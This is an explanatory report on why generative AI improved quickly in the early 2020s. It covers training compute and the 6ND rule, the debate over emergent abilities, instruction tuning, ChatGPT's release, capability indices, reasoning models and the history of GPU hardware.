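# Why generative AI became capable in the early 2020s: chips, spending, algorithms, data and developers

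## What changed between 2019 and 2023

Generative AI is software that produces new text, code, images or other material in response to a request. Such software dates back at least to the chatbots of the 1960s, but it improved very quickly over about four years. In February 2019, one of the strongest text generators could write a plausible page on a familiar subject about half the time. By March 2023, its successors could write working programs, answer questions on most subjects and hold conversations. Other systems could draw pictures from written descriptions. The most popular chatbot had by then passed 100 million users.

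Most disagreement about these events is over why they happened when they did. In the years before 2020, chips got cheaper, companies spent more, researchers found better methods, the web grew and more people entered the field. Because these changes happened together, it is hard to tell how much each one mattered. The question matters for forecasts because anyone who credits the spending should expect progress to slow when budgets stop growing, while anyone who credits better methods has less reason to expect that.

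### Neural networks, tokens and pretraining

All the systems below are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns an input, such as the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The adjustable numbers in that chain are called its parameters. They start out more or less random, and training changes them a little at a time to bring the output closer to the right answer.

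Language models work on tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. Three English words make about four tokens on average, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, the model is given text and predicts the next token. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters. Developers can use a large part of the public web for this because the text already contains the answers, so nobody has to label it. Web text also includes examples of many tasks, such as a French sentence next to its English translation, and a model that gets better at predicting such pages learns some of the task. Everything developers do to the model afterwards, such as training it to follow instructions, is called post-training.

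### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI presented GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that the model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. It could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more. About half its attempts were reasonable on popular subjects such as Brexit, but it did worse on technical ones. It repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. Despite these flaws, OpenAI was concerned enough about misuse to withhold the full model at first.

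GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that it could pick up a task from a few examples in the request, with no change to its parameters. Given examples of addition, it got 80.2% of three-digit sums exactly right. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the test sums and found only 17, so memorization explains little or none of this result. But GPT-3 got only about a quarter of four-digit sums right, and a smaller version with 13 billion parameters got fewer than one in ten three-digit sums right. In another test, about 80 people tried to tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones and were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People were right 86% of the time when the articles came from a deliberately bad model.

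In 2021 the same approach spread to pictures and code. On 5 January, OpenAI announced DALL·E (OpenAI, 2021), a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that made images from captions. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. One network compresses each picture into a 32 × 32 grid of image tokens. A transformer, the network design also used in GPT-2 and GPT-3, then learns to predict caption tokens and image tokens as a single sequence. The system could draw a tapir made of accordion. Human judges found its pictures more realistic than those of an earlier system 90% of the time, though each picture was the one another model had ranked best out of 512 attempts.

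*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, July 2021) introduced Codex, a set of GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters trained further on 100 billion tokens of public Python code. The researchers wrote 164 programming problems by hand, to keep the answers out of the training data, and ran each proposed solution against automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt, while a GPT model of the same size without the extra training solved none. Given 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2% at least once. A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers as they type.

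Generative AI reached the general public in 2022. Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images by learning to remove noise, could turn a written description into a high-resolution picture. It works on a compressed version of the image, which takes less computation than working on the pixels, according to *Food-500 Cap* (2023), a benchmark paper that tested several image generators. ChatGPT, released on 30 November, let anyone ask a descendant of GPT-3 questions and follow-ups in a chat window, and it had 100 million users within about two months. GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, could answer questions about pictures as well as text. OpenAI published neither its parameter count nor its training compute. Our World in Data estimates that GPT-4 was trained on almost 13 trillion tokens, more than 2,000 times the text of English Wikipedia, compared with an estimated 4 billion tokens for GPT-2.

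### The size of a training run

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to the resources used to train a model, since a large model may be trained on little data. Researchers therefore measure training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

A short formula gives a good approximation. Brown and colleagues derive it as follows. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Working back from the error to find how each parameter should change costs about twice that, so another 4. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

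training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a language model takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers often call this the 6ND rule. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so it took 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The GPT-3 paper gives 3.14 × 10^23, from the unrounded parameter count. A single NVIDIA RTX 3090, a high-end graphics card of the period, would need almost 290 years at full capacity to do this much computation, based on Our World in Data's figures.

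The rule leaves out the step in which a transformer relates the tokens of a passage to one another, which is typically less than 10% of the total computation for the models that Brown and colleagues looked at. It also assumes that a model uses every parameter on every token. Google's T5 uses only half of them on each token, so the factor drops from 6 to 3. The rule works well for most models of these years. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 5.46 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 325 billion tokens, and 5.63 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens. The rule gives the same two numbers. The two models took about the same amount of computation to train, although Gopher is four times the size of Chinchilla.

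The table gives the figures for five of the systems above. Those for GPT-2, DALL-E and Codex are calculated from the rule. The GPT-2 and DALL-E figures count only one pass through the data, so they are minimums, and the true figure for GPT-2 may be many times higher.

| System | Date | Parameters | Training data | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | about 4 billion tokens | at least 3.6 × 10^19 |
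| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | 3.14 × 10^23 |
| DALL-E | January 2021 | 12 billion | 250 million captioned images | at least 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Codex | July 2021 | 12 billion | 100 billion tokens, after pretraining | 7 × 10^21, after pretraining |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | unpublished | almost 13 trillion tokens | unpublished |

Codex is the exception here. Pretraining a GPT-3 model of about its size took 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so the further training on code added roughly a third. With that training, the model went from solving no problems to solving 28.8%. More of the same web text would probably not have done this, since Chen and colleagues found that all the plain GPT models they tested, small and large, scored close to zero. How a developer uses computation therefore matters as well as the amount, and it would be useful to measure the effects of both on the same scale.

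### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Software progress is usually measured by how much training compute it saves. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, defines it as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, achieved through better algorithms or better data. The factor by which the requirement falls is the compute-equivalent gain. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that factor.

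Suppose a developer needs 8 × 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain score, and a new training method reaches the same score with 2 × 10^22, a fourfold gain. If the developer adopts the method and still uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP, effective compute is 4 × 8 × 10^22 = 3.2 × 10^23. The model should perform as well as one trained with the old method and four times as much computation. If the developer also buys ten times as much computation the following year, the two gains multiply, and effective compute rises to 3.2 × 10^24, forty times its original level.

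Compute-equivalent gain assumes that an improvement yields the same gain in small and large training runs, which, according to the Epoch post, may be false for some of the most important improvements. The result also depends on the task used to measure performance. For example, training on code gives a very large compute-equivalent gain on programming problems, but perhaps none on French translation.

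### Five explanations

Most accounts of the timing put the weight on one or two of the following factors.

- Chips became cheaper for the work they did and better suited to neural networks. On this view, capable models arrived once price-performance, the computation a chip delivers per dollar, had risen far enough.
- Companies decided to spend far more on single training runs. They did so partly because of scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict how a model's error falls as it grows.
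- Researchers found better algorithms, above all the transformer, and so got more out of each FLOP.
- The web came to hold enough text, code and captioned pictures, and developers learned to select the useful part. For its largest source of text, GPT-3's developers filtered 45 terabytes of web pages down to 570 gigabytes.
- The field gained more developers, with more skill and better tools. One participant in the discussions behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) compared models of GPT-3's size to particle accelerator experiments, which need large teams with many kinds of expertise.

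People often combine several of these causes under the word "scaling". Our World in Data does this when it credits recent progress more to larger systems than to scientific breakthroughs. But a larger system can come from cheaper chips, a bigger budget or a bigger dataset, and these trends advance at different speeds and stop for different reasons. According to the Epoch AI post, better data may account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress.

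### The test of timing

Explaining the timing requires showing why the change did not come in 2015 and why it did not wait until 2030, which is harder than naming things that helped. The two years are arbitrary, but asking about each one can expose a different mistake.

Ramesh and colleagues trace modern work on generating images from text to 2015, when a system by Mansimov and colleagues produced new scenes from captions. For the next five years, researchers mostly refined the design of such systems and tested them on fairly small datasets, and the images often contained distorted or misplaced objects. Since the idea and a working prototype both existed in 2015, neither explains why image generators became capable only in the early 2020s. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that earlier models and datasets had been too small, and they tested this with DALL-E.

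Cheaper chips alone don't explain why generative AI became capable as early as it did. By Our World in Data's figures, the computing speed that a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.5 years, while the compute used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since 2010. Over five years, computing speed per dollar grows 4-fold and training compute about 1,000-fold. A developer on a fixed budget from 2015 onwards would have had to wait until 2040 for a thousandfold increase. Chips designed for neural networks may have improved faster than this average, but falling prices alone still point to a date well after 2030.

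Even a company rich enough to pay four times the price probably could not have built GPT-3 in 2015. The transformer dates from 2017, and the web pages in GPT-3's largest dataset date from 2016 to 2019. The engineering was not ready either. DALL-E's parameters took up 24 gigabytes, but each of its chips could hold only 16, so its developers had to split the model across eight chips. They also used low-precision arithmetic to save memory, and they describe getting this to work beyond a billion parameters as the hardest part of the project.

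A factor made the change possible if the systems could not have been built without it, and it set the date if its arrival a year earlier or later would have shifted theirs by about a year. The transformer fairly clearly made GPT-3 possible, but it is doubtful that it set the date, since it had been available for three years when GPT-3 appeared. Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged and describe their method as a relatively straightforward scaling up of model, data and length of training. The decision to pay for a much larger training run, and the ability to carry it out, are therefore more likely to have set the date of the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

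The same reasoning gives a different answer for ChatGPT, which came two and a half years after GPT-3. GPT-3 could already write passable news articles and learn tasks from examples, but most people had never used it. Which factor determined the timing depends a good deal on whether one means when the ability appeared or when the public could use it.

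## Whether the models improved suddenly or became useful suddenly

If the ability that the public discovered in 2022 had existed since 2020, the models may have improved steadily until they were good enough to be worth using. We would then look to chips, budgets and algorithms to explain why steady progress reached a useful level when it did, rather than why ability leapt. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether the improvement was sudden, mostly by looking at how test scores change as models grow.

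### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models scored no better than chance and large ones scored far better. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores, which showed no trend.

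On a test of short sums and multiplications, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA needed about 10^23. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with roughly 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. On another test, Word in Context, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google then trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, using about eight times as much computation, and it beat chance without the design changes they had suggested.

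Gradual improvement can look like a sudden leap when the models being compared are far apart in scale, which makes it hard to tell whether the largest models crossed a threshold around 2020. OpenAI's two largest versions of GPT-3 had 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so an ability that appears anywhere between those sizes is first seen at 175 billion. The gap in training compute between GPT-2 and GPT-3 was larger still. The data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* include an estimate of 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2, which assumes that the model went through its training text 20 times. GPT-3 took about 160 times as much.

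For tasks that models pick up from a few examples in the request, the thresholds that Wei and colleagues list also span a factor of about 190, from 1.3 × 10^22 to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. If training compute doubles every six months, developers need nearly four years to cover that range. So the abilities would appear over several years even if each one appeared suddenly.

### The effect of the scoring rule

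Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), offer a simpler explanation for the jumps. Many tests give a point only when the whole answer is right. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and the answer is L tokens long. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

chance of a fully correct answer ≈ p^L

If a model gets each token right with probability p = 0.90, it gets an entire 30-token answer right 0.90^30 ≈ 4% of the time. With p = 0.99, that rises to 0.99^30 ≈ 74%. The same improvement looks much less abrupt when measured by the average number of wrong tokens per answer, which falls from 3 to 0.3. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but the formula comes close to the published curves.

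Small tests exaggerate the effect. With p = 0.80, the model gets about one answer in 800 fully right, so it will usually score zero on a test with 100 questions and look as if it can't do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Longer answers showed the familiar jump under exact scoring, but the improvement was smooth when the researchers scored the same outputs by how many digits needed correcting. With more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance under exact scoring. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

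Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models assigned more probability to the right answer as they grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. But they doubted that scoring fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring also has a sharp threshold, because a model gets the point only if it rates the right option highest. When they rescored LaMDA with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the right answer, the jumps disappeared. But a model can also improve its Brier score by spreading its probability evenly when it doesn't know the answer, which complicates this result. On a four-option question, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option averages 1.5 when the score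 sums over all four options, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model scores twice as well, although it knows no more than the first. The arithmetic results are harder to explain away.

For someone using a model, though, exact match is often the right test, because a line of code with three wrong tokens doesn't run. The formula Schaeffer and colleagues use to argue against sudden gains in ability therefore also shows how steady improvement can make a model suddenly useful. As p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, a model goes from almost always failing to succeeding about three times in four. This may partly explain why some benchmark results surprised forecasters.

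### Later evidence of sudden learning

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the scoring argument didn't fully explain the apparent suddenness, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Several later experiments suggest that scoring explains much of it but not all.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by pretraining loss, their average error in predicting the next token, instead of by size. It followed models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. On eight of twelve test sets, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, the models scored at chance until loss fell to about 2.2. On the exam questions, the same threshold appeared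 in the probability that the models gave to the correct option, which is a continuous measure, unlike right-or-wrong scoring.

Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, which is better evidence of a late start than of a sudden improvement. Models of different sizes with the same loss also scored about the same, which weakens the link between size and ability. Loss is an imperfect guide too. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models can predict text equally well but differ sharply in their abilities when the material differs from their training data.

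Chance can also make gradual improvement look sudden. Researchers usually train one model of each size because training is expensive. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times on addition, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. They tested the models on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could do the task and one that mostly couldn't. The share that could do it grew gradually with size, but anyone who trained a single model per size could easily have seen a jump.

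Larger models gave a similar result. Zhao and colleagues took the half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5, randomly reset its final layers 80 times, and retrained it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly every copy scored around zero because it couldn't produce an answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into two groups. Above 20%, all of them scored at least about as well as guessing. The split at 10% remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy. In a mixture like this, adding more of the right kind of data has much the same effect as using a bigger model.

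Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when its ability jumps. They used saved copies of the Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, from ten training runs per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. A model's probability for the right number stayed very low, sometimes for thousands of training steps, and then rose sharply. At the same moment, parts of the network that had given about equal weight to all earlier tokens began to give more weight to the relevant ones. When the researchers copied these new patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version could also do most of the task. Larger models learned the patterns earlier and more reliably.

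GPT-3 has more than 400 times as many parameters as the largest of these models, so the result may not apply to systems of that size. But it suggests how both camps could be partly right. A single skill can appear abruptly in a single training run, but thousands of skills acquired at different times would add up to much smoother improvement. There may also be fewer separate jumps than the lists suggest. Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), attribute the supposed emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and the ability to learn from examples in the request. If they are right, one general skill could account for sudden gains on many different tests.

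### Training models to follow instructions

A pretrained model predicts the next token, so it doesn't necessarily do what someone asks. Given a question, it may continue with a list of similar questions, because web pages often contain such lists. GPT-3's users learned to get around this by writing prompts that looked like the beginning of the document they wanted.

OpenAI tried to fix the problem with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with the same architecture and further training. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the three-step method.

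1. People write good answers to a collection of requests, some of which came from users of OpenAI's models. The developers train GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations.
2. The model writes several answers to each request and people rank them. The developers use the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number for how much people would like it.
3. The first model practises on new requests. The reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning changes the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

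The reward model turns rankings into numbers through a simple rule. If it gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores 2 points higher than another has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to fit these predictions to people's rankings as closely as possible. People can usually compare answers faster than they can write them, and the reward model can then judge new answers without more human rankings.

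Raters preferred answers from the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By the 6ND rule, pretraining the smaller model took less than a hundredth as much computation. Tuning the full-size InstructGPT model probably took about 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Post-training also took a small share of the computation for some later models. Epoch AI estimates that it made up less than 4% for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024.

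The tuning mainly let people get at more of GPT-3's existing ability by asking, rather than making the small model more able than the large one. Scores on public tests of language processing barely changed, and some fell slightly. InstructGPT made up fewer facts and wrote less toxic text, but it still made simple mistakes.

The effect of such tuning also depends on how it is measured. Wei and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment at Google, training on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only at around 68 billion. That experiment measured whether answers were correct, while OpenAI asked people which answer they preferred. Nor was 68 billion a fixed threshold, since another group soon got smaller models of a different design to follow instructions.

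### What ChatGPT added

By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, programmers had been able to pay for GPT-3 for more than two years and for InstructGPT for most of 2022. Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5, the generation of models behind ChatGPT, to March 2022, more than eight months before the chatbot's release. So the launch didn't introduce a new level of ability.

ChatGPT did make that ability much easier to use. It was free, and people could use it without programming or knowing how to phrase a prompt. If an answer was wrong, they could ask for a correction in the next message. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a million users after five days. ChatGPT soon had 100 million, far more than had ever used the programmers' interface.

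Serving so many people takes a great deal of computation. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a 500-token answer from a model the size of GPT-3 takes 2 × (1.75 × 10^11) × 500 ≈ 1.75 × 10^14 FLOP. Training GPT-3 used as much computation as 1.8 billion such answers, or 18 for each of 100 million people. OpenAI hasn't published the size of the model behind ChatGPT, so each answer may have taken less computation than this. Even so, a free service on this scale depended on cheap serving as well as on a good model.

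The price of using the models fell quickly. In March 2023, OpenAI began to sell access to ChatGPT's model at a tenth of what it had charged for earlier GPT-3.5 models. Other developers matched the performance of older models with much smaller ones. In April 2024, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 116.6 on Epoch's index of capabilities, while PaLM, a model from two years earlier with 540 billion parameters, scored 114.6. The difference is well within the margin of error, but Llama 3 needs only about a 67th as much computation per token.

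*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that efficiency gains of this sort cut the cost of running a model of given quality by about a factor of three each year, in addition to the savings from cheaper chips. The post attributes most of this to distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. That would mean models of a given quality usually become cheap to use a year or two after the first expensive one.

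### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Comparing the public's date with the technical record requires a measure that covers many models and several years. No single test does this well, because older models score zero on a test hard enough for GPT-5, and GPT-5 gets nearly everything right on a test easy enough for GPT-3. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that puts the capability of models and the difficulty of tests on one scale. The method can compare two models that took different tests by using the scores of other models that took both.

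Epoch used a closely related method for a mathematics index in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), where the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that best fit all the recorded answers. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

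Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the best score at each date between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the rate of improvement rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 on 8 April 2024, 16 months after ChatGPT came out. The exact date is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, but even the earliest date is more than three months after the launch.

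The table combines scores on the index with time horizons from the same data. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. These horizons come from METR's original set of tasks.

| Model | Date | Index score (error range) | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | November 2019 (full release) | none | 2 seconds |
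| GPT-3 | May 2020 | none | 9 seconds |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104 (82–110) | none |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 119 (104–122) | 36 seconds, for a version from September 2023 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 (115–133) | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 127 (118–131) | 6 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 (140–144) | 39 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) | 2 hours 17 minutes |

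The table doesn't show much of a leap around the launch of ChatGPT. In the year after GPT-4, when public interest was enormous, the best score on the index rose by only about one point. Time horizons grew fairly steadily, increasing 36-fold in the 33 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 54-fold in the 32 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of almost five hours.

The index is of little use for the years before 2022, however. Epoch found only two usable points from 2019 and 2020 and left those years out, so the index can't show whether GPT-3 was a leap over GPT-2. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI's short summary of the same work, advises caution about all scores from before 2023. The range for OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022, runs from 10 to 119, and its upper end is as high as GPT-3.5's score. Epoch's search for the turning point also skipped the earliest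 tenth of the dates. With these gaps, the search could find an acceleration in 2024 but not in 2020.

Because the units are arbitrary, nobody knows whether going from 110 to 115 is as much of an improvement as going from 145 to 150, and a different scale could make the bend in the curve sharper or flatter. Time horizons have more natural units and partly support the existence of a bend, since Epoch finds that their growth also sped up by 40%, though in October 2024.

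### Reasoning models and tools

The acceleration of 2024 coincided with the first reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. Wei and colleagues had earlier described how prompting a model to write intermediate steps improved its answers to mathematical word problems, but only for models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. They also suggest that some problems need large models because a solution with many sequential steps may require about as many layers to work out in a single pass. Writing the steps down lets the model pass through its layers again for every token and use its earlier work.

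Reasoning models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can check. The model tries a mathematics problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This can take much more computation than tuning InstructGPT did. Epoch AI estimates that the further training that produced the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 added about 18% to the computation already used for DeepSeek-V3. The time horizon rose from 18 to 27 minutes, though the error ranges overlap.

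Epoch AI tested four measures for an acceleration and found strong evidence of one in its main index, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. The best fit used one line for reasoning models and another for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the improvement at 14 points a year for the leading models since September 2024 and 6 for models without reasoning.

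The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual programming problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. Progress in other fields may have been slower. Epoch also notes that developers began to use more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computation per answer at about the same time, so it's hard to say which mattered most.

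Gains like these are hard to express in compute-equivalent terms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts human feedback, reasoning, tools and the ability to handle images in a separate category of important changes that can't sensibly be expressed as training efficiency. For example, a model without web search can't answer questions about this morning's news, however much computation its developers spent on pretraining the year before.

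### The abrupt parts of the change

Access changed most abruptly, because ChatGPT gave anyone with a web browser a kind of model that had previously been for programmers. The tuning that made the model worth using took longer, but OpenAI released InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT within a single year. The computation used to train OpenAI's language models had also jumped, about 160-fold in the 15 months between the announcements of GPT-2 and GPT-3. It is least clear whether the models' ability rose suddenly. By METR's measure, it rose fairly steadily after GPT-3, but the few measurements from before 2020 are too rough to show whether GPT-3 itself was a leap.

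OpenAI could probably have released a chatbot earlier. Researchers had published work on learning from human preferences in 2017, and GPT-3 was ready by 2020. A chatbot built on GPT-3 in 2021 would have been noticeably worse than one built on GPT-3.5. InstructGPT scores about 105 on Epoch's index, 14 points below GPT-3.5, though the error ranges overlap. The earlier chatbot might still have found a large audience, since people liked the tuned models much more than the originals. A different product decision could therefore have moved the public boom by a year or so. But OpenAI could not have produced GPT-3 without a training run on that scale, which required enough chips at a price it was willing to pay.

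## Chips and the falling price of computation

Chips from 2012 could in principle have done the arithmetic for GPT-3's training run, but it would have taken about 80 times as many of them as chips from 2020. Most of the difference comes from circuits that do only matrix multiplication, which makes up nearly all the work of training a neural network.

### Why neural networks run well on graphics chips

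A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip originally designed to draw video games. Drawing a frame means doing much the same small calculation for millions of pixels. An ordinary processor (CPU) has a modest number of powerful cores that can switch quickly between different jobs. A GPU has thousands of simpler cores, and groups of them carry out the same instruction on different numbers at the same time.

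Neural networks suit this arrangement. In a typical layer, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the weights are the model's parameters. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so each token takes a million multiplications and about as many additions. The outputs of a layer don't depend on each other, so a chip can work on all of them at once. Training also sends many tokens through the layer together, so the chip multiplies a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights. Working back from the error to correct the weights takes more matrix multiplications.

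Matrix multiplication also lets a chip use each number it fetches from memory many times. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ FLOP but involves only 3n² numbers, counting the two inputs and the result. If each number takes up two bytes and the chip moves it only once, the chip does 2n³ ÷ 6n² = n/3 FLOP for every byte it moves. That is 33 FLOP per byte for n = 100 and 333 for n = 1,000. Large models have large matrices, so they keep a fast chip busier than small models do.

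### From programmable GPUs to matrix units

Early graphics chips (GPUs) had separate circuits for different steps of drawing. In 2006 NVIDIA, the largest maker of GPUs, replaced these circuits with uniform cores that could do a wider range of arithmetic (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). In 2007 it released CUDA, a system for writing general-purpose programs for those cores.

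One of the strongest such chips of the next few years was the K20X, which NVIDIA launched on 12 November 2012 (Smith, 2012, *NVIDIA Launches Tesla K20 & K20X*). It had 2,688 cores, each able to do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, and ran at 732 million cycles a second. Its peak speed was therefore 2,688 × 2 × 732 million ≈ 3.9 trillion FLOP per second. In its data sheet, NVIDIA (2013) recommends the chip for uses including seismic processing, weather modelling and computational finance, but doesn't mention machine learning.

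The K20X did its arithmetic on 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, but neural networks can work with less precise ones. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit number and half the time to move, and the circuits that multiply it are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. NVIDIA's P100 of 2016 had hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, which raised its peak speed from 10.6 trillion FLOP per second in 32-bit arithmetic to 21.2 trillion, by NVIDIA's figures. A very small correction to a parameter can round to zero in 16 bits, so training programs often multiply in 16 bits and keep the running totals in 32.

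The V100 of 2017 brought a larger change by adding 640 tensor cores, circuits that do only matrix arithmetic. In one clock cycle, a tensor core multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds a third. Each of the 16 numbers in the result takes four multiplications and four additions, so a tensor core does 64 of each per cycle, while an ordinary core does one of each. NVIDIA (2019) gives a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second for the tensor cores and 15.7 trillion for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip. It also advertises a 12-fold gain in training speed over the previous generation, but that figure appears to be based on the P100's 32-bit speed. The gain over the P100's 16-bit speed is sixfold.

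NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, raised the peak to 312 trillion operations per second. Its data sheet also lists 624 trillion, but the chip reaches that speed only if at least two of every four numbers in a matrix are zero. The lower figure applies to a model like GPT-3.

Google achieved a similar result with a different design, the tensor processing unit (TPU). It introduced TPUs in 2016 to run trained models and designed later versions for training as well. A TPU has a large grid of multiplying units that pass numbers directly to their neighbours, so it needs to access memory less often.

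With these changes, chips do 16-bit matrix arithmetic about eight times as fast, on average, as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). Ordinary 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years, so it would have taken about seven years to improve that much.

### Memory and the links between chips

Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Epoch AI finds that the amount of memory on machine-learning chips and the speed at which they can read it each doubled only about every four years. To stay fully occupied, the K20X had to do about 16 FLOP for every byte it read from memory, and the V100 about 139. By the n/3 formula, a V100 would spend part of its time waiting for data when multiplying matrices with fewer than about 400 rows and columns. NVIDIA reduced the problem by introducing stacked, high-bandwidth memory with the P100. This memory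 could deliver 732 gigabytes a second, nearly three times as much as the K20X's.

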